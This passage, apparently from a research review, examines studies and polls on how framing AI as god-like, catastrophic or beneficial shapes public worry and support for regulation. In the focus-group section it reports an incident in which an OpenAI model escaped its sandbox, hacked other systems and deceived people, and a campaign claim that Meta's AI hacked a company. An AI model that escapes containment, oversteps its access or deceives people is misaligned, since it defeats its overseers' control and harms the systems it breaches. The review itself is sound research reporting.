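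The environmental result applies only partly to superintelligence. Electricity use is a current, measurable harm with a familiar remedy in environmental rules, while superintelligence is hypothetical and regulating it might mean an international ban. People could find such a ban either more urgent or more far-fetched than environmental rules. The size of the environmental effect is therefore little help in predicting how a warning of machine rule would change support for AI or its regulation.

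The pattern may carry over better to warnings about superintelligence. The negative text changed the belief it discussed about five times as much as it changed support for regulation, and a warning about superintelligence could likewise frighten people without making them much more supportive of regulation. The text discussed only energy and emissions, but it also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, so criticism of one narrow issue can apparently affect a person's general view of AI.

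### Opposing messages and fading effects

Outside experiments, people rarely hear only hopeful or only fearful descriptions of AI. A voter might read Sam Altman's promises and a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky on the same day. If the messages are equally persuasive, their effects on the voter's views may cancel out.

People who read both sentences in 2020 averaged 2.55, between the two groups who read only one. This is consistent with the sentences cancelling each other out, but the average was not clearly different from either group's, so the experiment could not show that they did. The balanced statement in the three-country survey gives better evidence that the two sides are unequal. It raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, but would have raised it by only about 2 if the optimistic and pessimistic statements had carried equal weight. Readers may have given the bad news more weight,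 or the balanced politician's emphasis on uncertainty may itself have made intervention seem wise.

The same survey suggests that messages often change the views of people who initially disagree with them. The optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among those who had been optimistic. The researchers found no clear difference in these effects between people who knew more about AI and those who knew less.

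Changing people's opinions also did not make them act. Battiston and colleagues offered everyone a choice of three petitions on Change.org. Among those shown no statement, 45% said they would sign one. The pessimistic statement did not clearly change that share, although it did affect demand for intervention. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered it by about three percentage points. Only around 3% of all participants actually signed, which is discouraging for groups that collect signatures, such as the Future of Life Institute.

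The changes in opinion did not seem to last either. About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences between the groups. With around 750 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference would be about five percentage points, so they could have missed an effect that had shrunk to two or three points. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump had won the US presidential election and the German government had collapsed, which may have outweighed the effect of reading a few paragraphs about automation.

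Years of films, headlines and sermons may affect people even if they forget one statement. Repetition could build up an attitude that no single message creates, or it could make people tired of the subject. The comparison groups had also lived through that coverage. Someone who read nothing in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment had probably still heard of the Terminator. Framing experiments therefore measure the effect of one more message on people who have already absorbed many, and by 2026 people have absorbed much more about AI than they had in 2020.

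### Agreeing with a quotation

Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* and asked them to judge quotations from well-known people without naming the writers. They did the study for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes efforts to stop American states from regulating AI.

| Source of the quotation | What it said | Agreed |
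|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | America should cut red tape so its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

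Andreessen's quotation comes closest to the saviour image, and it was the least popular. Almost as many people disagreed with it (31%) as agreed. Hawley's quotation describes a tyranny, but one in which people use AI to rule. Altman also promised a much better future, yet only 18% disagreed with him, perhaps because he tied the promise to scientific progress and didn't ask anyone to accept a duty.

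However, this was not a framing experiment. Participants judged quotations in a random order, which kept the order from favouring any one of them, but the researchers did not show different quotations to different groups and then compare the groups' views on regulation. The quotations also differ in too many ways for us to tell which words people liked. Almost anyone can agree that engineers should have a conscience, even someone who opposes every proposed AI law. A cleaner test would show half the sample Andreessen's words with the moral obligation and the other half the same words without it.

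Toscano and Stone ran a randomised experiment in the same survey, on candidates for Congress. Each person considered a Democrat or a Republican who held one of three positions on AI, then said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting laws that make AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. This is evidence that voters reward candidates who support some kinds of regulation, though people are poor judges of what would change their vote. The experiment did not test the effect of hopeful or fearful descriptions, because the researchers varied the candidate's position on AI but not how the candidate spoke about it.

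### Telling people that AI is not conscious

If calling AI god-like makes people afraid, describing it as an ordinary computer process might calm them. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that researches how to communicate about social issues, advises campaigners to define AI as a process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, then add that it "isn't aware or conscious like humans are".

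In focus groups and interviews, some participants said that AI thinks for itself and could one day "take over". After reading that AI has no consciousness, they seemed reassured and began to talk about it as something people control. The focus groups had only 36 participants, and no comparison group read something else. People in a guided discussion may also adopt the view they have just read.

FrameWorks Institute's larger experiments do have comparison groups. The institute published them in 2026, but it surveyed the 7,867 participants between July 2022 and March 2023, partly before ChatGPT came out. The experiments tested 32 short messages, mostly about bias in AI and how to prevent the harm it does. Two messages explaining how people choose the data, design the system and interpret the results reduced agreement that AI does not need humans, by 4.4% and 6.2% compared with people who read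 nothing.

The researchers also asked whether participants supported particular policies, such as a federal body to regulate AI, but they graphed no effects on those answers. So their results are evidence that a message can correct a misconception, but not that it makes people want more or less regulation. With 32 messages and several outcomes for each, a few apparent successes would also occur by chance.

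In its calming message, the institute treats fear of an AI takeover as part of a misconception that AI is an intelligent being, but the argument for existential risk does not depend on consciousness. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without being aware of anything, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what a superintelligence would do, whatever it feels. Telling readers that AI is not conscious therefore does not address the risk of a takeover. The message may suit a campaign about biased policing software, but it may also lower interest in AI safety research for a poor reason.

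### No direct test of god-like language

Nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment testing whether calling AI a god, a saviour or a tyrant changes people's support for regulation. Claims that such language alarms voters, pacifies them or makes them laugh are therefore inferences from other kinds of evidence.

Several researchers have studied closely related questions. The Skynet pictures from 2020 are probably the closest test of the image of a machine tyrant, and they had no clear effect without a matching sentence. In *From tools to thieves*, people chose their own metaphors, and Karataş and Cutright only prompted people to think about God.

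Other experiments separately vary attributes that god-like framing combines. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) described an AI to 2,702 people as autonomous, sentient, both or neither, to distinguish the effects of autonomy and sentience. Myers and Everett found that people considered an AI more dangerous when told it had suddenly become more intelligent, and more trustworthy when told it had become more moral. The word "god" may suggest both intelligence and morality, so its overall effect is hard to predict from either result alone.

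A direct test would be fairly cheap. Everyone would read the same paragraph about what an advanced AI might be able to do, and only the last sentence would differ:

- **God:** such a system would be like a god.
- **Saviour:** it would be humanity's saviour.
- **Machine tyrant:** it would rule over people.
- **Human tyrants:** its owners would use it to rule over people.
- **Plain:** it would be more capable than any expert.

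The plain version would serve as the comparison. Participants would then answer separate questions about whether they support developing such a system, whether governments should regulate it, whether public money should pay for AI safety research, and whether the paragraph sounded like science fiction. The last question matters because opposite reactions can cancel out in an average. If the word "god" made some readers demand a ban and others dismiss the subject, average support for regulation might not change.

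To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one between the two sentences in 2020 (*d* = 0.17), the experiment would need about 550 people per group, or nearly 2,800 for all five versions. An effect half that size would require four times as many, because the number needed in each group is roughly 16 ÷ *d*², where *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Several of the experiments on jobs and the environment had enough participants to test a sentence about gods as well.

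## Whether warnings of extinction persuade people or distract them from present harms

Emily Bender and other critics say that warnings of human extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Many people who issue those warnings assume that plain talk about extinction will move the public to demand action. Researchers have been testing both claims since 2024, and neither has done well. Headlines about extinction did not reliably make readers less concerned about present harms. But when Americans chose the messages most likely to make them act, extinction came last of six themes. (These studies used secular warnings, so they bear only indirectly on god-like framing.)

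### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

The best evidence on distraction comes from three online experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They surveyed 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

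One randomly chosen group read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short opening text. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks such as biased decisions and misinformation, and benefits. They judged how capable AI is of causing each outcome, how likely it is within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should rate immediate risks lower than those who read nothing.

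The headlines made extinction seem more credible. Ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of *immediate* harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
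| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. After they corrected for testing so many, only one figure in the table, a rise of 0.18, was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed that level.

That fall is the only real sign of distraction, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which was large enough to make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But the two results for impact differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the second sample was British, and each person in it rated one randomly chosen immediate harm instead of all of them. Warnings of extinction could therefore still distract people slightly under some conditions.

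A more basic limit is that participants can give high ratings to bias, job losses and extinction together, whereas a person with one evening a month for politics has to choose among them. The experiments also showed people five headlines only once, and the article's results concern beliefs about risks, although the researchers also recorded whether people supported and signed a petition. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

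### Journalists, funders and legislators

Many critics worry more about institutions than about individual readers, because parliaments have limited time for AI and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI as humanlike, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals. It leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

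*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges each step of the argument that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. Critics say, for instance, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. The paper questions whether the talk caused the investment and, even if it did, whether the investment would draw attention away from present harms. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction.

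Warnings of extinction surged in the spring of 2023, which makes that year a rough test of whether they distract people from present harms. Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright rose, when they should have fallen if attention to AI's dangers were a fixed quantity. In August the Ford Foundation granted $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, more than twice its 2021 grant. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But Britain's AI Safety Summit in November devoted three of its four roundtables on risks to subjects related to existential risk.

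These facts are evidence against the critics' simplest claim, that every gain for one cause is a loss for the other. But a subtler version could still be true, because ChatGPT raised interest in almost everything to do with AI, and present harms might have gained even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate threats, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The paper also raises the question of whose harms go unnoticed when wealthy countries set the agenda, citing misinformation in Kenya as an example. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed only Americans and Britons, so they cannot say whether extinction headlines make readers care less about people elsewhere.

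### How far a warning raises concern

Even a warning that distracts nobody may fail to persuade. Persuasion can mean making people more concerned, winning their support for new rules, or getting them to act, and success with one does not guarantee the others. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines had a clear but modest effect on concern, raising it by about a quarter of a point out of five.

Longer warnings seem to have more effect, though the studies of them are weaker. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 people in the United States one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But the study had no comparison group, and 20 of the readers were Wilson's friends and relatives. Wilson also asked readers how the text had changed their views, and people who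 have just read an alarming text may say it affected them because that is plainly the expected answer. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, but the differences between the four texts could easily be due to chance.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a roughly hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes, presenting the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Audience questions followed. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

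For the main question, people chose from seven bands to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, since the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9% and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

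| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, as we would expect if the arguments were new to them. However, participants reported their familiarity only after the event, when those who had just changed their minds may well have felt that they had known little beforehand. The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it means almost nothing.

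The survey had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being in a room where the main speaker expects disaster. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may have felt social pressure, which anonymous polling reduces but does not remove. They also did not survey people again weeks later. The audience was unusual because its members had chosen to attend an evening about a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did.

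People's average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 out of 5. But they took no test of their knowledge, so the rise doesn't show that they became better informed.

### A real incident compared with warnings from executives

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which participants turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about each line as they hear it. The script moved from present problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, to catastrophic risks and then to rules that could reduce them.

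The July script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The August script instead described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its "sandbox" (a closed test environment), hacked others and engaged in deception. The incident involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the research group METR spent six days investigating it, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

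It makes sense that an incident would persuade people whom an executive could not. Someone who suspects, as Bender does, that company leaders exaggerate their products' power has reason to discount their warnings, but can accept that a break-in happened without trusting anyone's motives.

But these were focus groups, not a representative sample, and Engagious gives no figures for their size or how far opinions moved. The incident was also one of several changes to the script, any of which might have helped. Engagious dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanizing, and openly admitted that the risks sound like science fiction.

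The August participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek* without being prompted. The films seem to have made them take AI more seriously, perhaps because they had just heard about a real case and used the films to make sense of it. Amodei, by contrast, has argued that talk resembling science fiction makes people take AI less seriously.

A story may not have to be true to persuade people. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a study that compared several accounts of harm from AI. The most compelling was an invented story, set in the future, about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. The others came from news reports. An identifiable victim might therefore matter as much as a real event, though a nerve agent is also more frightening than most news.

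Surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of the danger, give a further hint that incidents matter. Without mentioning AI, it asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who listed AI was 7% in December 2022, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in its latest survey, in 2026. With 300 people in each survey, the last increase is larger than chance would usually produce. The Observatory suspects that faster progress and a summer of "rogue AI" stories caused it, but has no way to check. Because the question itself brings up extinction, the answers show that more people connect AI with it, but not that more people worry about it.

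In July, Engagious's participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but were willing to accept particular rules. If this is true of the wider public, campaigners don't need to convince voters that AI could kill everyone before asking for such measures. The six policies did not include a ban on superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute wants and which is harder to justify to someone who doubts the danger.

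Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants disbelieved many of its "miraculous" claims about health, longevity, food and the economy. They did not accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This suggests that the image of AI as a saviour is unpersuasive, at least when a script promises everything at once. But Engagious was looking for a message in favour of safety rules and calls this the "opposition" script, so an AI company's advertisers could probably write a more convincing one.

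### Which warnings make people want to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work at the Seismic Foundation and write as members of the AI safety community who want the public to press for regulation. They believe the risk of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want to find that warning people about it works badly.

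They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using a method called maximum difference scaling:

1. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes.
2. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, so a person saw each message about three times.
3. From each set of four, the person picked the most and the least compelling.
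4. A message scored well if people often picked it as the most compelling and seldom as the least. A score near zero meant that the two happened about equally often.

Forcing people to choose between messages prevents them from rating every message highly, as they can with ordinary ratings. Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while people tended to reject those about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk averaging lowest.

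In the paper's detailed results, the theme ranked last or second-last of six for most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract's description of it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is therefore overstated.

The scores are also purely relative. One theme has to rank last even if all six would move people to act, and the top theme might move hardly anyone. Every participant saw every theme, and nobody had to sign anything, so the test doesn't measure how many more people would act after reading one message than after reading another or none.

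Three messages are a small sample for a whole theme. One line about an AI therapist that made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. A poorly chosen line could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way, although jobs and children did better than the other themes across several styles of message.

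### Why extinction might be a weak message

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. According to terror management theory, people avoid reminders of their own death and defend themselves against them. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through a machine takeover.

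The researchers admit that they are applying theories from other fields and have no direct evidence that these mechanisms operate with AI. Their results fit the first explanation badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better. Google searches for "AI suicide" surged in August 2025, after news of the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, and searches for "AI regulation" rose too. If people avoided the subject of death, they would have avoided that story. The third explanation fits much better, because a parent can easily imagine losing a child.

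Disbelief could also explain the ranking. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely has little reason to write to a legislator about it, however they feel about death. Disbelief seems to be at least part of the problem, since a real incident seemed to reduce it in the Engagious groups.

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, but people ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people see AI as part of what is already making their lives harder, and that campaigners should begin with those difficulties.

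They also used the survey to look for people who might act. Software sorted the respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions about AI and the world. The most promising groups included the "World Guardians", who are fairly affluent, vote, sign petitions and worry about climate change. Of this group, 57% were worried about AI making decisions in war, and 60% thought there was too little regulation. Many of the people most ready to act are therefore concerned about AI's largest dangers.

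### Petitions, protests and parliaments

A British trial had results similar to those of the American message test. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the index to the highest-scoring harm, in which case 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. The Lab's funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, says that the research is meant to help AI safety campaigners.

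More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This figure combines readers of all the texts, so it doesn't show that any particular harm persuaded them. The post also doesn't always report other people's data accurately. According to the post, the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI had halved in two years, to 36%, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues describe that concern as steady at around 60% in various polls.

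Extinction came last in both countries, but the top theme depended on which others were listed. Jobs came first among the six themes that Trippenbach and colleagues used, but these did not include the environment, which came well ahead of jobs in Britain.

Crowd size is a cruder measure. The same post contrasts a London protest in February 2026 by PauseAI, which campaigns on the risk of extinction, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people came to the protest, while more than 1,800 signed the petition. The comparison is unfair, because signing takes a minute and a protest takes most of a day, and it is already out of date. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports that about 1,000 people joined a PauseAI rally on 21 November, and that hundreds joined a march two weeks later that the environmental group Extinction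 Rebellion helped to organise. Warnings of extinction evidently bring some people out to protest, though still very few.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about familiar harms will lead to protection against unfamiliar ones. A law prompted by chatbots and teenage suicide might require companies to test models before release and submit to independent audits, and regulators could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. The researchers concede that such a law might only set age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing to control a superintelligence. Some campaigners already appeal to both kinds of harm. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) opens by reporting that "Meta's AI hacked a real company", then asks for a temporary pause in developing dangerous systems.

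Legislators may respond differently from the public. The campaign group ControlAI talks to British parliamentarians directly about extinction, and more than a hundred of them, from several parties, have publicly backed its call for safety measures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* credits the group with leading two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment in March 2026. The evaluation compares how well ControlAI and eight other British campaigns, on subjects such as climate change, recruited parliamentarians. It doesn't compare the extinction message with a different message about AI, so persistent lobbying may explain much of the success. A lobbyist can also spend an hour answering one legislator's doubts, which isn't possible with a headline or one-line message.

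## How worried people are and what they want done

Most Americans are worried about AI and want the government to regulate it, but few rank it among the most important issues. In recent polls, the share who appear to fear extinction ranges from about a quarter to three-quarters, depending on the question, and the share who appear to want AI development halted ranges from a fifth to almost two-thirds. The pollsters asked about danger, control and speed, not about gods, so their results are only indirect evidence of how people feel about AI as a god-like power.

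### More worry than enthusiasm

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all of them. He used only surveys that recruit people at random, because anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel, and people who click carelessly or as a joke can make a rare opinion look common. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a random sample.

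Even random samples give very different figures for how many people like AI. In a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults, 9% were more excited than concerned about AI, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 37% took a middle answer. In October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI was good or bad for society, and 42% said good and 57% bad, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Nearly everyone in that poll picked a side, and many people who would have taken Pew's middle answer probably called AI good, so Pew's 9% understates how many people see some good in AI.

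Worry has grown, though not steadily. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. The ratio is now more than five to one, though some of the change may be due to the 2021 wording, which referred to "computer programs" and included a definition. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% over the same period, so people making up their minds could explain much of the rise. By September, after a summer of stories about rogue AI agents, 53% expected more harm than good, so the stories apparently did not change what people expected from AI in their own lives.

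People also worry more about society than about themselves. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Nearly half (48.6%) thought AI would be highly risky for society, but only half as many thought it would be highly risky for themselves. In the same survey, 65.9% agreed that using AI in science and technology would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and 59.4% agreed that it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. Those shares add up to 125%, so at least a quarter of the sample must have expressed both the hope and the fear.

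Few people in that survey thought AI had anything like divine goodness or judgement. Only 20% agreed that generative AI, which produces text and images, can tell right from wrong, and 22% agreed that it can make the right decisions without human supervision.

American polls don't reliably show how people in other countries feel about AI. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes what Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West," in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. This does not fit well with Uyar's expectation that people who rely on AI will revere it. But rich and poor countries also differ in wages, schools and news coverage, so the comparison cannot show that using AI makes people afraid of it.

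### A third of Americans, or three-quarters

Fear of extinction looks very common or fairly common, depending on which answers are counted. Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, although the three answers it lists add up to 63%. The figure may be higher because the poll came just after the Anthropic engineer's resignation and the industry leaders' calls for a slowdown.

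The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June, before most of that news. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

| Poll (2026) | Counting milder answers | Counting only the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
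| Politico, September | 63% see at least a moderate risk | 37% see a significant risk or are almost certain |
| ABC News, October | – | 33% see a high risk |
| The Argument, May–June | – | 27% think it likely |

The share of people giving strong answers varies much less between polls than the headlines suggest. Roughly a third of Americans are seriously afraid that AI will end humanity, and perhaps another third are uneasy about it. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned." Roser concludes from the 73% that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is fair if a small risk counts.

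In Politico's poll, 17% were "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity, while Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 22% saw a very small risk or none. His headline overstates these results, because the 26% who called the risk moderate did not say they were terrified.

Respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll had to choose which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. This fits the image of people ruling through AI better than the image of AI as a tyrant, although the question was about harm and did not mention ruling.

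Other dangers also worry more people than extinction does. In the October poll that ABC News reports, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack into secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. People can fear this loss without thinking of AI as a god, but it is also the final stage of Uyar's "technocratic theocracy". Almost twice as many people saw a high risk of it as of extinction.

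### Support for rules

Large majorities favour almost every form of AI regulation that pollsters have asked about. In September, 91% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. When asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, 86% said yes and 9% were opposed. The second result is more convincing evidence of support, since few people object to safeguards when no drawback is mentioned.

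The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 randomly recruited adults from 24 to 28 September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, which is President Trump's main argument against slowing down.

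In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, giving less weight to people who failed attention checks. Its paper *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) puts support for federal oversight between 59% and 78% "depending on how the question is framed". The 78% came from a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, and the 59% from a question about national-security testing of the most capable models.

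This range reflects more than wording, because the eight questions behind it describe different policies. A voter can want safety standards but not want security agencies to run the tests. The choice that produced 78% was also rather easy, because the option for standards mentioned preventing AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, while the option for no regulation left responsibility for illegal activity with users.

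The institute's questions on data centres are a cleaner test because the proposed ban had identical wording each time. A local ban was chosen by 57% of people when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, and by 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails. Support for the ban was therefore a third lower when people had a moderate way to object.

The highest figure in the report is the 86% who agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, particularly sensible-sounding ones that mention no drawbacks, so a forced choice might have produced a lower figure. The AI Policy Institute also acknowledges that the question did not specify how the switch would work. It could mean cutting the power to a data centre or withdrawing customers' access to a model. Yudkowsky and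 Soares would say that a superintelligence might prevent anyone from doing either. The 86% want people to be able to overrule these systems, but their answer does not show whether they think that will be possible.

### Slowing down, pausing and banning

Most Americans seem to want AI regulated but not stopped. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The AP-NORC interviews found similar views. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought development was too fast, 8% thought it was too slow, and about a quarter were content with the pace.

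Support for actually stopping depends heavily on the other choices.

| Poll (2026) | Main alternative to stopping | Share who chose to stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Mandatory safety and security standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Slowing down | 30% |
| Politico, September | Continuing, because of the benefits | 48% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | No regulation | 63% |

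The proposals differ slightly. The AI Policy Institute's option was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, while Politico's was that AI is already "good enough" and development should pause. Still, where people could choose something between a halt and full speed, fewer than a third chose the halt. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 47% preferred to slow down.

In the same AI Policy Institute survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which seems to contradict the 21% result. This is close to what the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* demands. But a voter may think that mandatory standards would provide that control, or that systems slightly better than today's are acceptable and superhuman ones are not. Campaigners who cite the 82% as support for a ban leave out how many people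 prefer standards when offered that option.

The Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults directly about superhuman AI between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Of these, 64% wanted companies either to wait for proof that they can make the technology safe and keep it under control, or never to build it at all. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. Respondents, who had just read a description of the technology, also rated lists of reasons for and against developing advanced AI. The highest-rated reasons against were extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power, while solving major social and scientific problems was among the top reasons in favour.

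In the same survey, 73% favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% favoured an immediate pause. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% supported both. They may have wanted a pause now and slow development afterwards, but some were probably just expressing disapproval of how AI is being developed now, rather than choosing a specific policy.

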